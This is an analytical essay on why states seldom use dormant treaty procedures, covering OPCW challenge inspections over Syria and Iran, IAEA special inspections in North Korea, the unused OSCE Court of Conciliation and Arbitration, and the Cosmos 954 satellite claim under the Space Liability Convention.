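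Once the inspectors are inside, a procedure called *managed access* governs what they can see. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether particular banned or controlled substances are present. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it withholds is unrelated to chemical weapons.

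The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a sample of rooms at random. In the workshop's hypothetical case, they entered five of the fifteen rooms in a research laboratory. If one room held the evidence, they had a one-in-three chance of picking it. With two such rooms, the chance of finding at least one was 1 − (10/15 × 9/14), or about 57 percent. Some experts thought this a poor use of random selection, which suits identical storage bunkers better than laboratories. Several would have let the team look through every open door before choosing.

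A preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the inspection team's return, and a draft final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. The final report goes to every member. The Executive Council then considers whether a breach occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, the Council can consider making that state pay some of the cost.

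### A vote to stop, with no vote to start

The Council can stop an inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Neither the requesting nor the accused state may take part in the decision. Some draft AI treaties copy this *negative voting rule*, under which a step goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

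Three quarters of the Council's 41 members is 31, so an attempt to stop an inspection fails if 11 members do not vote for it, whether they oppose it, abstain, miss the meeting or are barred from voting. If both states in the dispute sit on the Council, they account for two of the 11, and the requesting state needs only nine others to withhold their votes.

The Council normally decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, which is 28 votes. If that rule applied here, a requesting state would have to persuade 28 governments to accuse another member, some of them probably unsure of the evidence. Under the negative rule, hesitant governments that do nothing allow the inspection to go ahead. Participants in Tucker's workshop thought a successful vote to stop an inspection was extremely unlikely. Many Council delegates were based in Brussels at the time and might not have reached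 The Hague within 12 hours.

For challenge inspections, q in the earlier inequality (the chance that the trigger lets the body act) is close to 1. An accused state has no legal veto, though it could still breach the treaty by refusing to let inspectors in. So the difficulty of starting an inspection cannot explain why nobody has asked for one.

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and under threat of American military strikes. That year the Council told the Secretariat to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the inspection unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council itself kept no power to stop such an inspection. According to Trapp, no state used this route either.

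### Secrets and clean results

One explanation is that requesting an inspection exposes intelligence. Council members pass what they learn to their governments, so a secret that reaches the Council will probably leak. The inspectors also need fairly precise information to search a large site. The workshop proposed that a state write a vague request, based on press reports and other open sources, and have its observer give the inspectors details in confidence. But the accused state can refuse the observer, although the final report records a refusal.

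In 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held several thousand metric tons of agent. Iran denied it, and the United States never requested an inspection. Tucker has suggested that the United States may have been unwilling to disclose the intelligence behind the charge.

This is plausible even though the United States had already made the accusation in public, because an accusation can be general, while a request has to identify a site. Naming the site reveals to the accused government which of its facilities a foreign power has been watching, and may help it find the source of the intelligence. It also gives the government time to move the evidence.

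The explanation works less well for Syria. On 7 April 2018 a gas attack on the rebel-held town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. They were evidently willing to reveal which sites they suspected. Greengarden adds that thousands of videos from Syria would have supported a request without any secret source. But the videos mostly showed attacks and victims, and a challenge inspection of a laboratory requires some reason to suspect that laboratory.

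A government may also fear that inspectors will find nothing, as happened at Barzah. The Council had ordered inspections there twice a year from November 2016. In March 2018, three weeks before the missiles struck, the Director-General reported that the two most recent inspections had found no banned or controlled chemicals and no activity that breached the treaty.

Greengarden gives several reasons to doubt those clean results. Syria learned of the first inspection on 19 January 2017, postponed it on security grounds and admitted the team on 25 February, more than five weeks later. Inspectors did not visit every area. The chemical of concern may have been chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses and is not on the Convention's lists. Greengarden argues that a challenge inspection, with 12 hours' notice and monitored exits, would have been harder to evade. The shorter notice would have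 made evasion harder, but finding chlorine at a pharmaceutical laboratory would still have proved little without evidence of what Syria meant to do with it.

An inspection that finds nothing can be worse for the accuser than no inspection. Suppose, for illustration, that a government is 80 percent sure a site is part of a weapons programme, and that inspectors would have a 30 percent chance of finding evidence if it is. If they find nothing, the government should still be about 74 percent sure, because 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) = 0.74. But the accused state can now tell everyone that the OPCW has cleared it.

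The experts at Tucker's workshop saw this danger and proposed lowering expectations. A state that cheats would almost certainly refuse entry to a building full of weapons, since the penalty for refusing would be smaller than for being caught. Inspectors could expect to find at most a pattern of anomalies. The experts advised the requesting state to say from the outset that it wanted to clarify a concern and that an inconclusive inspection would not prove innocence. Lowering expectations becomes harder the longer the power goes unused, because people expect the first request to expose something spectacular.

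Fear of finding nothing explains the lack of a challenge inspection in Iran better than in Syria. Iran denied having chemical weapons, and a failed search would have embarrassed Washington. In Syria, United Nations and OPCW investigators had already attributed several chemical attacks to government forces by 2017, so an empty laboratory would not have cleared the government.

### Retaliation and the fear of a bad start

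Tucker also lists the risk of a retaliatory inspection. A state that demands access to an Iranian or Syrian base may soon face a demand for access to one of its own, and the first such demand would make later ones seem more normal. The United States had particular reasons to worry. Trapp notes that in the years after 1997 it was late in passing its implementing law and declaring its chemical industry. Cuba also accused it of breaking the treaty at the Guantanamo Bay naval base.

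Greengarden thinks this risk is manageable. Several states could make the request together, so that none stands out as the accuser, and the Council would probably block a retaliatory request as frivolous. The second point conflicts with Greengarden's argument that the Council is very unlikely to reach the three-quarters majority needed to block an American request, since the same rule would apply to a Syrian one. At the Conference in November 2018, 30 states voted for a Chinese and Russian draft decision on the integrity of the OPCW and 82 voted against. If the 41 Council members split in the same proportion over a Syrian request, about 11 would decline to block it, just enough for it to proceed. Those votes were on a different question, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a requesting state could not count on the Council to shield it from a retaliatory request.

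Managed access gives more protection. British officials ran trial inspections at their own government sites and concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access if staff prepared carefully. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States have also held trials. However, the experts found that the briefings at American military sites were among the worst because the hosts tended to tell the inspectors as little as possible. A government that is uncomfortable with a trial inspection will probably be reluctant to invite a real one.

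Fear of a retaliatory inspection also can't explain why states with few military secrets haven't requested inspections. In November 2017, Colombia and Estonia joined Saudi Arabia and the United States in sponsoring a Council decision that blamed Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Either Colombia or Estonia could have requested an inspection. They may have lacked good information on particular sites, or expected other kinds of retaliation, such as lost trade.

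Another worry is that a first inspection would go badly and discredit the procedure. Trapp reports that this seems to have weighed on states over Syria, where they feared harm to the procedure as well as the political risk. The worry had a practical basis. The OPCW has no aircraft of its own and would probably send inspectors on commercial flights. At the time of the workshop it employed few interpreters, and it estimated that a team could analyse only about five to seven samples on site within 84 hours. Inspectors in Syria also faced a war, and the OPCW team sent to investigate the Douma attack in April 2018 could not enter the town for almost a week after reaching the country.

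This worry explains why a state would avoid starting with Syria, but not why nobody started with an easier case in the previous sixteen years. The workshop's participants thought that one or two challenge inspections a year would be good for the treaty, and some wanted to lower the threshold for requesting them. But they struggled to describe a suitable first case, which had to be serious enough to justify the accusation without causing much political damage. An unfounded request could do as much harm as continuing to make none. Trials between friendly states avoid this problem because nobody is accused, but for the same reason they don't show that a government with something to hide would admit inspectors.

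### Whether the power deters

A more favourable view is that the power works without anyone using it. The negotiators intended it partly as a deterrent. Routine inspections cover declared sites, so a state that wanted to cheat would do it elsewhere. The possibility of a challenge inspection makes this riskier, because the state would always have to be ready to clean up its secret plant within five days of a warning. John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, defended the power in January 2002 as both a deterrent and a way to find facts.

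On this view, states may have made no requests because there was little to inspect. The view is hard to test, because nobody can count the weapons programmes that governments considered and abandoned. By 2018, states had destroyed more than 97 percent of declared stockpiles under the Convention, but this success mostly concerns weapons they had admitted to owning, whose destruction routine inspectors could watch. Many members may also never have wanted chemical weapons.

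Syria is the clearest counterexample. After it joined the Convention in 2013, any member could request an inspection of undeclared sites there, yet its forces went on using chemical weapons. Its declaration was also incomplete. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026), Sabrina Dallafior, the Director-General, told the Conference in November 2026 that OPCW teams had verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs from the time of Bashar al-Assad, whose government fell in 2024. A challenge inspection might not have found them, but the power to request one was meant to deal with hidden stocks.

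Despite this one failure, the power to demand a challenge inspection may still have deterred other governments, especially any that valued their reputation and had less need of chemical weapons. Assad was fighting for survival and had Russian support, and Guzman's argument, described earlier, predicts that a tribunal or inspectorate will do little to restrain a government in that position.

Deterrence also depends on whether a potential violator expects another state to request an inspection. The public record contains accusations and general remarks like Bolton's, but no known case in which a state threatened a challenge inspection and the accused state then corrected its behaviour. Such cases could have occurred in private consultations. Officials and analysts were warning in 2002 that the power would lose credibility if it remained unused. Since then, the lack of a request over Syria has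 given other governments evidence that even repeated poison-gas attacks may not lead to one.

### What states used instead

The Convention gives members several procedures that are less confrontational than a challenge inspection. A state that doubts another's compliance can ask it directly and must receive an answer within 10 days. It can also send its question through the Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours, with the same 10-day deadline for the answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can ask the Director-General to convene experts, and the state can request a special session of the Council. If the doubt is not resolved within 60 days, the state can request a special session of the Conference of the States Parties.

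China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust the steps for consultation before it requests a challenge inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the convention's text supports the EU. It says members "should, whenever possible" try consultation first, "without prejudice" to their right to request an inspection, and negotiators had changed "shall" to "should" in the draft. The political expectation of prior talks is stronger than the legal one. According to Tucker, many governments would take a request without such talks as an insult, but talks warn a cheating state that it is under suspicion.

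Before the Syrian war, members generally dealt with doubts about compliance through bilateral contacts or the Council's ordinary powers. Trapp thinks this worked reasonably well, though sometimes slowly. The Secretariat sent staff to help governments correct faulty declarations, and the Director-General made quiet diplomatic approaches when reports of chemical attacks appeared, as with Sudan. Much of the trouble in the early years came from governments that lacked the laws or staff to carry out the treaty, and accusing them of cheating would have done little to help.

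After a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain also avoided a challenge inspection. It opened a criminal investigation, demanded an explanation from Russia outside the Article IX procedure, and asked the OPCW for technical help to confirm the agent's identity. The evidence was in Britain, so Britain could get what it most needed by inviting inspectors in. Inspecting a suspected laboratory in Russia would have been much harder, and Britain never formally pursued the question of an undeclared Russian programme at the OPCW.

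Syria led to a whole series of substitutes:

| Year | Body or mission | Who could start it | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | UN Secretary-General's mechanism | The Secretary-General | Establish whether attacks had taken place |
| 2014 | OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | The Director-General, with Syria's consent | Establish whether attacks had taken place |
| 2014 | Declaration Assessment Team | The Director-General, with Syria's consent | Resolve gaps in Syria's declaration |
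| 2015 | Joint Investigative Mechanism | The UN Security Council | Identify who was responsible |
| 2018 | Investigation and Identification Team | A vote of the OPCW Conference | Identify who was responsible |

The UN Secretary-General's mission, which used OPCW staff and procedures, confirmed that sarin was used at Ghouta. Syria joined the Convention only while that investigation was under way. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission then investigated reports of new attacks. The Director-General set up both the Fact-Finding Mission and the Declaration Assessment Team under his general authority and with Syria's agreement, and the Council endorsed them afterwards.

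These bodies did not require any single government to make a formal accusation and bear the consequences. Like the Fact-Finding Commission's good-offices missions, they made asking easier by avoiding the procedure that states had negotiated for the purpose. Most of them also investigated attacks, which means starting with victims and bomb sites, whereas a challenge inspection suits a suspected factory or store. The treaty has a separate procedure for investigating alleged use, which a victim state can request, but Syria was unlikely to request an investigation of attacks that its own forces had carried out. Another member could have requested one as a challenge inspection, but none did.

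The convention's members had not negotiated terms of reference for the substitutes, so their scope depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would accept. Trapp argues that this left the substitutes open to charges of bias and weak procedure. Russia and Syria disputed the mission's conclusion that a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine had been used at Douma, questioning its choice of witnesses and laboratories. A challenge inspection would have followed rules that both countries had accepted on joining the convention, although they could still have disputed the result.

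The Joint Investigative Mechanism lost its mandate after Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018, after a diplomatic campaign by Britain, a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW the task of identifying those responsible. The OPCW then set up the Investigation and Identification Team. Opponents said the decision amounted to amending the treaty without following the amendment procedure. States were therefore willing to put political effort into the problem and to outvote Russia, but they did not use their existing power to request a challenge inspection.

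The likely reason is that they expected little to come of an inspection's findings. When the Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Syrian forces, the Executive Council could not agree on a response. The Convention allows the Conference to suspend a member's rights or recommend collective measures, but by 2019 it had never invoked that article. A report on a weapons laboratory would have gone to the same divided Council. The prospect of deadlock lowers V, the value of using the body in the earlier inequality, even if the inspection itself succeeds.

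The United States used force to punish Syria and deter further chemical attacks. It launched 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base in April 2017 after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and it called the 2018 strikes a response to Syria's continued use of chemical weapons. An inspection could have taken more than a week before anyone wrote a report, so it would not have served either purpose quickly. The strikes had modest results. Aircraft were taking off from Shayrat again within hours of the 2017 strike, and the Pentagon acknowledged after the 2018 strikes that Syria probably still had some ability to use chemical weapons.

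Since Assad's fall, the OPCW has been able to look for hidden weapons with the help of Syria's new government. The search still depends on money from other states, and Koblentz reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (October 2026) that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### Special inspections of nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, can use a similar power without an accusation from another government. Under its standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, it can ask for a *special inspection* when the information it has from a state, including the results of routine inspections, is not enough for it to do its job. But it needs the state's consent for access beyond the usual places, and if the state refuses, the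 Agency's Board of Governors can only demand cooperation and report the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

The Agency carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992 at the request of the new government, which wanted to clear up nuclear work done under its communist predecessor. In North Korea, inspectors took samples that contradicted the government's claim to have separated plutonium only once. In February 1993 the Agency's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites. The Board called on it to comply, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

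The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal put off the disputed inspection for years, and the inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003.

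The request did help, because the refusal drew the Security Council's attention and contributed to the pressure for a deal. It also showed that a refusal could provoke a crisis the inspectors could not resolve. The Agency made no further request in the next two decades, even after Syria stopped it from returning to a site that Israel had bombed in 2007. The Agency later judged that the site had very likely been a reactor. Having an international official make the accusation had not made the power much easier to use.

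Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency took another approach in 1997, when they approved a model agreement that widens routine access. The more than 130 states that have accepted it must declare more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to additional places, often on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can use much of this access without alleging a breach.

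## The OSCE Court of Conciliation and Arbitration

The OSCE Court of Conciliation and Arbitration, in Geneva, was set up to settle disputes between members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Thirty-four of the 57 members have joined the 1992 Stockholm Convention, which created the Court. Any of the 34 can start a case against any other without the other's permission, but none has done so since the Court opened in 1995. The Court's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, still describes dealing with "a first case" as the goal, and no case has become public since.

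The Court has no permanent judges. Each member state appoints two conciliators, one arbitrator and one alternate arbitrator for six years, and the Court assembles a panel from these lists for each dispute. An unpaid Bureau, made up of a president and four other members, runs the Court with one part-time employee. Since 2019 the Court has asked its members for 95,000 Swiss francs a year, an average of about 2,800 per state. In 2025 it spent 110,588 francs and received 91,759.

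### From a Swiss draft to a court

*The OSCE Court of Conciliation and Arbitration* (Lutz, 1997) traces the idea to September 1973, when Switzerland proposed a European dispute settlement system to the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the Cold War forum that later became the OSCE. According to Ahmadov's *The OSCE system of peaceful settlement of disputes*, neutral countries liked the draft, but both blocs thought its obligations too burdensome. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 kept only a general promise to settle disputes peacefully. Government experts met in Montreux in 1978 and in Athens in 1984 without agreeing on a method. In Athens, the Soviet Union and some of its allies refused any role for a third party.

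That changed as the Cold War ended. In 1991, experts in Valletta agreed on a procedure that let one side of a dispute ask outsiders for advice, but the other side could stop it just by asserting that the dispute touched on its territory or national defence. The next year France and Germany proposed a court, and the French constitutional judge Robert Badinter had a group of experts draft the treaty.

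The United States, Britain and Turkey objected to the project. Opponents argued that it would duplicate existing bodies, threaten the unity of international law and turn a political forum into a legal one. They also expected it to split the CSCE, since some states would never join. As an alternative, Britain proposed a conciliation procedure that states could opt into. The United States also proposed an alternative, "directed conciliation", under which the CSCE's members could tell two states to try conciliation, and those two would have no vote on the decision.

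Foreign ministers adopted the Court and both alternatives in Stockholm in December 1992. The compromise was easy to accept because the Court would bind only states that joined it. The convention entered into force on 5 December 1994, and the Court opened on 29 May 1995 with Badinter as its president.

### How a case would start

The convention, which the Court reprints in its *Key Documents*, offers two procedures. The first is conciliation. A state files an application that describes the dispute and names one conciliator. The only condition is that negotiations have failed to settle the dispute within a reasonable time. The other state then has 15 days to choose its own conciliator. If it does not, the Bureau chooses for it, so a state cannot block the case by failing to respond. The Bureau adds three more conciliators, and the five hear both sides in confidence and propose a settlement.

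Each state has 30 days to accept the proposal. If either refuses, the report goes to the OSCE's ministers. The convention does not say what they should do with it.

The second procedure is *arbitration*, in which a panel chosen for the case gives a binding decision. It needs the consent of both sides. They can agree on it for a particular dispute, or each can make a standing declaration that accepts arbitration with any other state that has made one. Six states have made such declarations, all for a limited time:

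| State | Year of declaration | Length | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1993 | 10 years | 2003 |
| Denmark | 1994 | 10 years | 2004 |
| Finland | 1995 | 10 years | 2005 |
| Greece | 1995 | 5 years | 2000 |
| North Macedonia | 1998 | 5 years | 2003 |
| Malta | 2001 | 10 years | 2011 |

The 2022 edition of the Court's documents lists no renewals, so no two members seem to have been bound to arbitrate with each other since Finland's declaration lapsed in February 2005.

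This weakened conciliation too. The negotiators designed it as the first of two steps. If conciliation failed, a state that had made a declaration could face arbitration 30 days after the report reached the ministers. Today a state that rejects a conciliation proposal faces no further step.

Between members, a request for conciliation is almost certain to start a case (q in the earlier inequality is close to 1). Applying is also inexpensive, because the Court pays the conciliators from its budget and each state pays only its own expenses. The applicant doesn't have to accuse anyone of a war crime or reveal which buildings its spies are watching, as a state might when asking for a fact-finding inquiry or a challenge inspection. No state has applied, which suggests that states expect little from the result.

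Settlements made under threat of a case are also unlikely to explain why the Court is idle, because a state that can refuse the proposal has little reason to make concessions to avoid a case. There cannot have been secret cases either, since the Registrar must report every request to all OSCE states.

### Who stayed out

Britain, the United States, Turkey, Spain, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic never signed the convention. Russia, Canada, Belgium, Bulgaria and Slovakia signed but did not ratify it. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Serbia and Kazakhstan are also not members. Both states are members of the Court in only 561, or 35 percent, of the 1,596 possible pairs among the 57 OSCE states.

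The pairs of states the convention doesn't cover include those in the region's most dangerous disputes: Russia with Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova; Azerbaijan with Armenia; and Turkey with Greece and Cyprus. States outside the convention can still use the Court if both sides agree, but the parties to these conflicts never have. Ukraine instead took Russia to arbitration under the United Nations law of the sea convention, and the tribunal gave its award on 22 April 2026 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Issuance of Award in the Dispute Concerning Coastal State Rights*, 2026).

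Membership therefore explains why the Court had no part in the region's wars, although a conciliation panel would probably have achieved little anyway. The Court also cannot handle conflicts inside a state, as Lutz pointed out soon after it opened. Emmanuel Decaux, its president from 2019 to 2025, gave a broader explanation in an OSCE interview. He said that disputes between states are rare, and that friendly governments settle theirs by negotiation while hostile ones may be in too deep a crisis for conciliation to help.

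### Where members took their disputes

Decaux's account leaves out disputes between states that are neither close to war nor able to settle by themselves. Several pairs of members have had one since the Court opened, and they took it to other forums:

| Dispute | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liechtenstein and Germany, over seized property (2001) | International Court of Justice | No jurisdiction, 2005 |
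| Romania and Ukraine, over their Black Sea boundary (2004) | International Court of Justice | Boundary drawn, 2009 |
| North Macedonia and Greece, over NATO membership (2008) | International Court of Justice | Greece in breach, 2011 |
| Germany and Italy, over lawsuits for Nazi crimes (2008) | International Court of Justice | Italy in breach, 2012 |
| Croatia and Slovenia, over their border (2009) | Panel created for the case | Award in 2017, which Croatia rejects |
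| Lithuania and Belarus, over migrant smuggling (2025) | International Court of Justice | Filed May 2025 |

These disputes were within the Court's remit. Its own description, *The Court's work*, lists territory and sea boundaries among the subjects the Court can handle.

One possible reason the Court has gone unused is Article 19 of its convention, which makes it give way to other procedures. A panel must stop if the dispute is already before a court that both sides are obliged to accept, or if they have agreed to settle it only by other means. Even after conciliation has begun, either side can end it by taking the dispute to such a court. If another body is already working on proposals for the dispute, the conciliators must wait. Nine members also made reservations under this article, mostly to protect their right to use other procedures.

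Article 19 was a natural answer to the complaint about duplication, and it means that the Court will usually lose any dispute that another court can decide. But it did not force the states in the table to go elsewhere. Romania, for example, could have begun with conciliation. However, its 1997 agreement with Ukraine allowed either state to take the boundary to the International Court of Justice if talks failed. Romania could therefore get a binding ruling from experienced judges without first going through conciliation, whose outcome Ukraine could refuse. This gave Romania's alternative the higher value in the inequality.

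Liechtenstein's case is a better test because its alternative failed. Liechtenstein accused Germany of treating property that Czechoslovakia had seized from Liechtenstein's citizens in 1945 as German. The International Court of Justice dismissed the case in February 2005 because the dispute stemmed from events before 1980, when the treaty Liechtenstein relied on took effect between the two countries. The Stockholm Convention has no such cut-off date. Article 19 would not have prevented conciliation either, since no court whose jurisdiction both states had to accept had ruled on the merits. Both countries had belonged to the OSCE Court since 1994, so Liechtenstein could have applied the day after the dismissal. It never did, perhaps because Germany had contested the claim for years and could have refused any proposal from the conciliators.

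No court had jurisdiction over the border between Croatia and Slovenia. The two countries could have agreed to take the dispute to the OSCE Court for arbitration, but they set up their own panel and negotiated its mandate as part of a deal on Croatia's entry into the European Union. In 2015 newspapers published recordings of Slovenia's arbitrator discussing the case with a Slovenian official, and Croatia withdrew. Decaux may have had this in mind when he told the OSCE that existing mechanisms seemed better than "improvisations", which had sometimes proved counterproductive. However, similar contacts could happen at the OSCE Court, because its arbitration panels also include one arbitrator appointed by each side.

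### Unfamiliarity and the missing first case

Supporters of the Court often say that too few people know about it, which may be true of politicians and the public. Carl Magnus Nesser, then head of legal affairs at Sweden's foreign ministry, told a seminar that the Court must become more visible, the OSCE reported. But the officials who advise governments on where to take a dispute can hardly be unaware of the Court, since some of them are on its lists. Albania, Denmark, France and Lithuania have all appointed senior foreign ministry lawyers to them.

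Neglect is a more likely explanation. In October 2025, 12 of the Court's 34 member states had no valid appointments on its list, though the annual report counts one of them, Croatia, among the states that made appointments that year. San Marino and Ukraine have never appointed anyone. A state can choose any conciliator on the list, so the gaps would not stop a conciliation, but they suggest that about a third of the members do not expect to need the Court soon.

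The lack of a precedent probably matters too, because a government that went first could not tell its parliament how long the case would take or whether the conciliators would be any good. Still, states sometimes go first. In 2016 Timor-Leste began a conciliation with Australia over their sea boundary, using a compulsory procedure in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea that no state had used before. It led to a boundary treaty in 2018.

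Christian Tomuschat, the Court's president before Decaux, treats this case as a model in *Conciliation under the Convention on Conciliation and Arbitration within the OSCE* (2025). He credits the conciliators' persistence and urges others to work as actively with the parties. But Timor-Leste had few other options. Australia had withdrawn in 2002 from binding rulings on sea boundaries, and conciliation was the strongest procedure that Timor-Leste could start alone. Most of the OSCE Court's member states have either had a stronger procedure available or not thought the dispute worth the trouble.

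### Whether an idle court does any harm

The Court's defenders reply that it costs little, is ready to act and may be needed one day. Tomuschat calls it "extremely cheap", and the Court's *History and mandate* lists its low costs and small staff among its advantages. Decaux compares the Bureau to a lighthouse keeper.

The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose a successful conciliation saved two states 5 million francs (an invented figure) in legal fees and lost trade. At 95,000 francs a year, the Court would pay for itself with one such case about every 53 years. But the saving should be measured against what the states would have done otherwise. If they could have reached the same settlement through a panel of their own, the Court would have spared them only the work of setting one up. Its value as a reserve comes mainly from disputes in which one state wants a third party and has no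 other way to bring one in. Liechtenstein was in that position after 2005 and did not use the Court.

Decaux also argues that old procedures can be revived. His example in the annual report is the Moscow Mechanism, an OSCE procedure for sending experts to investigate human rights abuses, for which he was twice a rapporteur. This is encouraging for dormant bodies in general, but the Court meets a different need. It offers two governments a private conversation, whereas the Moscow Mechanism allows ten states acting together to send a mission without the accused state's consent, and the mission's report can be used to condemn that state in public.

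The claim that the Court is ready is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it is cheap. At the end of 2025 it had reserves of 108,589 francs, about one year's spending. It has not increased the amount it requests from members since 2019, although prices have risen by 10.8 percent, and the Bureau expects it will eventually have to. A first case would probably require extra money, which the member states would have to approve.

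An idle body could still do harm if governments used it as an excuse to avoid stronger obligations. Lutz considered whether the Court was a "mere alibi institution" and decided that it was not, because it might lead to a compulsory system. No such system has followed, but there is little sign that the Court has done harm. Members have kept going to the International Court of Justice, and the OSCE Court cannot have fragmented international law, as its opponents feared it would, because it has never ruled. Article 19, which sends cases elsewhere, also meant that no state had to give up another procedure to join. An idle body is more dangerous when governments have relied on it and so dropped another safeguard.

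### Plans to bring it into use

As president, Tomuschat focused mainly on scholarship, with a series of books on conciliation and a colloquium. Decaux planned practical guides, a better website and the basic documents in all the OSCE's official languages. The Bureau also prepared scenarios for a first case, and since 2020 the University of Ljubljana has run mock arbitrations under the convention for students. Addressing the OSCE's Permanent Council in October 2025, Decaux offered the Court as a facilitator before a dispute becomes a formal case. He has also encouraged states that are not party to the convention to use the Court by agreement.

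Decaux thinks such efforts have a limit, because a court that looked for customers "like a salesman" would lose its impartiality. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Leaders of the OSCE Court brief PA President, Secretary General and Vice-Chair* (2023) mentions advisory opinions as another possible use, but the convention provides only for conciliation and arbitration.

Andreas Zimmermann, a German law professor who succeeded Decaux in November 2025, has continued the outreach. His plans for 2026 included talks to European governments' legal advisers in Tallinn and to the Permanent Council, and perhaps a gathering of member states in Geneva, where the Court "lacks visibility". He also hopes more states will join.

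All of this would make the Court better known, but a state that applied would still get only a proposal that its opponent could refuse. Member governments could change that by renewing their arbitration declarations, so that a refusal could again lead to a binding decision.

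## The claims commission for damage by space objects

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 sets out who pays when a satellite, a rocket or a piece of debris from one country harms people or property in another. If the governments cannot agree on compensation, either can demand a three-member claims commission. About 100 states have joined the treaty, but no commission is known to have met. The obvious occasion for one was in 1978, when a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite crashed in northern Canada, but the two governments settled the claim between themselves.

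### How a claim works

The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) defines a "launching state" as any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If a private company launches a satellite from Florida, the United States is liable for the damage even if its government had no part in the project. When a launch has several launching states, a claimant can demand the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

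A launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the claimant has to prove that the object caused the damage but not that anyone was careless. The launching state avoids liability only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. For collisions between objects in space, a state is liable only if it was at fault.

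Only a government, not the victims themselves, can present a claim under the treaty. It does so through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage, and does not have to try the launching state's courts first. If the two governments have not settled within a year after the claimant hands over its documents, either can ask for a commission. Each names one member, and together they choose a chairman. If they cannot agree, the United Nations Secretary-General chooses. If one side names nobody, the chairman decides the case alone, so a launching state cannot prevent a commission by refusing to name a member.

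However, a commission's decision is binding only "if the parties have so agreed". Otherwise the commission gives a recommendation, which the parties must consider in good faith. The commission must publish the result either way, so a government that rejects a recommendation does so publicly.

A United Nations document records that in November 1971 Canada proposed a clause under which states could agree in advance to be bound by the commission's awards in disputes with any other state that did the same. The General Assembly left the treaty text unchanged and, in the resolution approving it, merely noted that states were free to make such declarations (United Nations, 1971). The United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1975) shows that Canada made one when it joined in February 1975. The Soviet Union seems never to have done so, and without a Soviet declaration or a special agreement, Canada could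 get only a recommendation.

### The crash of Cosmos 954

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite with a uranium reactor on board, on 18 September 1977, probably to track American warships. It went out of control in early January 1978, and the United States, which was following its descent, warned Canada on 19 January that it might come down there. The Soviet government gave Canada no warning because it expected any debris to fall near the Aleutian Islands, according to a Canadian foreign ministry lawyer, Farand (1980), in *L'apport du Canada en matière de responsabilité internationale*.

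On 24 January the satellite broke up over Canada and scattered debris across some 124,000 square kilometres, mostly in the Northwest Territories. Canadian and American teams searched until October, first from aircraft with radiation detectors and then on foot. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some lethally so. But Canada's nuclear regulator estimated that the teams had recovered only about 0.1 percent of the satellite's power source, according to Health Canada's *COSMOS 954*.

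The operation cost Canada nearly 14 million Canadian dollars, but Canada claimed only 6,041,174.70 dollars, which it reduced to 6,026,083.56 dollars in March 1979. It left out what it would have spent anyway, such as normal staff wages, along with about three million dollars of American help and any interest up to that point.

Canada's statement of claim, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reprints in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), relied mainly on the Convention's rule of absolute liability. Canada argued that radioactive debris had caused "damage to property" by making part of its territory unfit for use. It also argued that the Soviet Union should pay for the search and cleanup because they were reasonable steps to limit that damage. Canada also relied on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and on general international law, under which it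 said the satellite's intrusion had violated its sovereignty.

The facts were not in serious dispute, because Soviet officials had admitted that the debris came from their satellite, but the law was less certain. The Convention defines damage as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property, and the debris hurt nobody and knocked down no buildings. The space lawyer Peter Haanappel argued in 1978 that this definition could not cover the cost of preventing harm that never happened or that nobody could measure. Farand broadly defended the claim but conceded that the Convention might not cover such costs.

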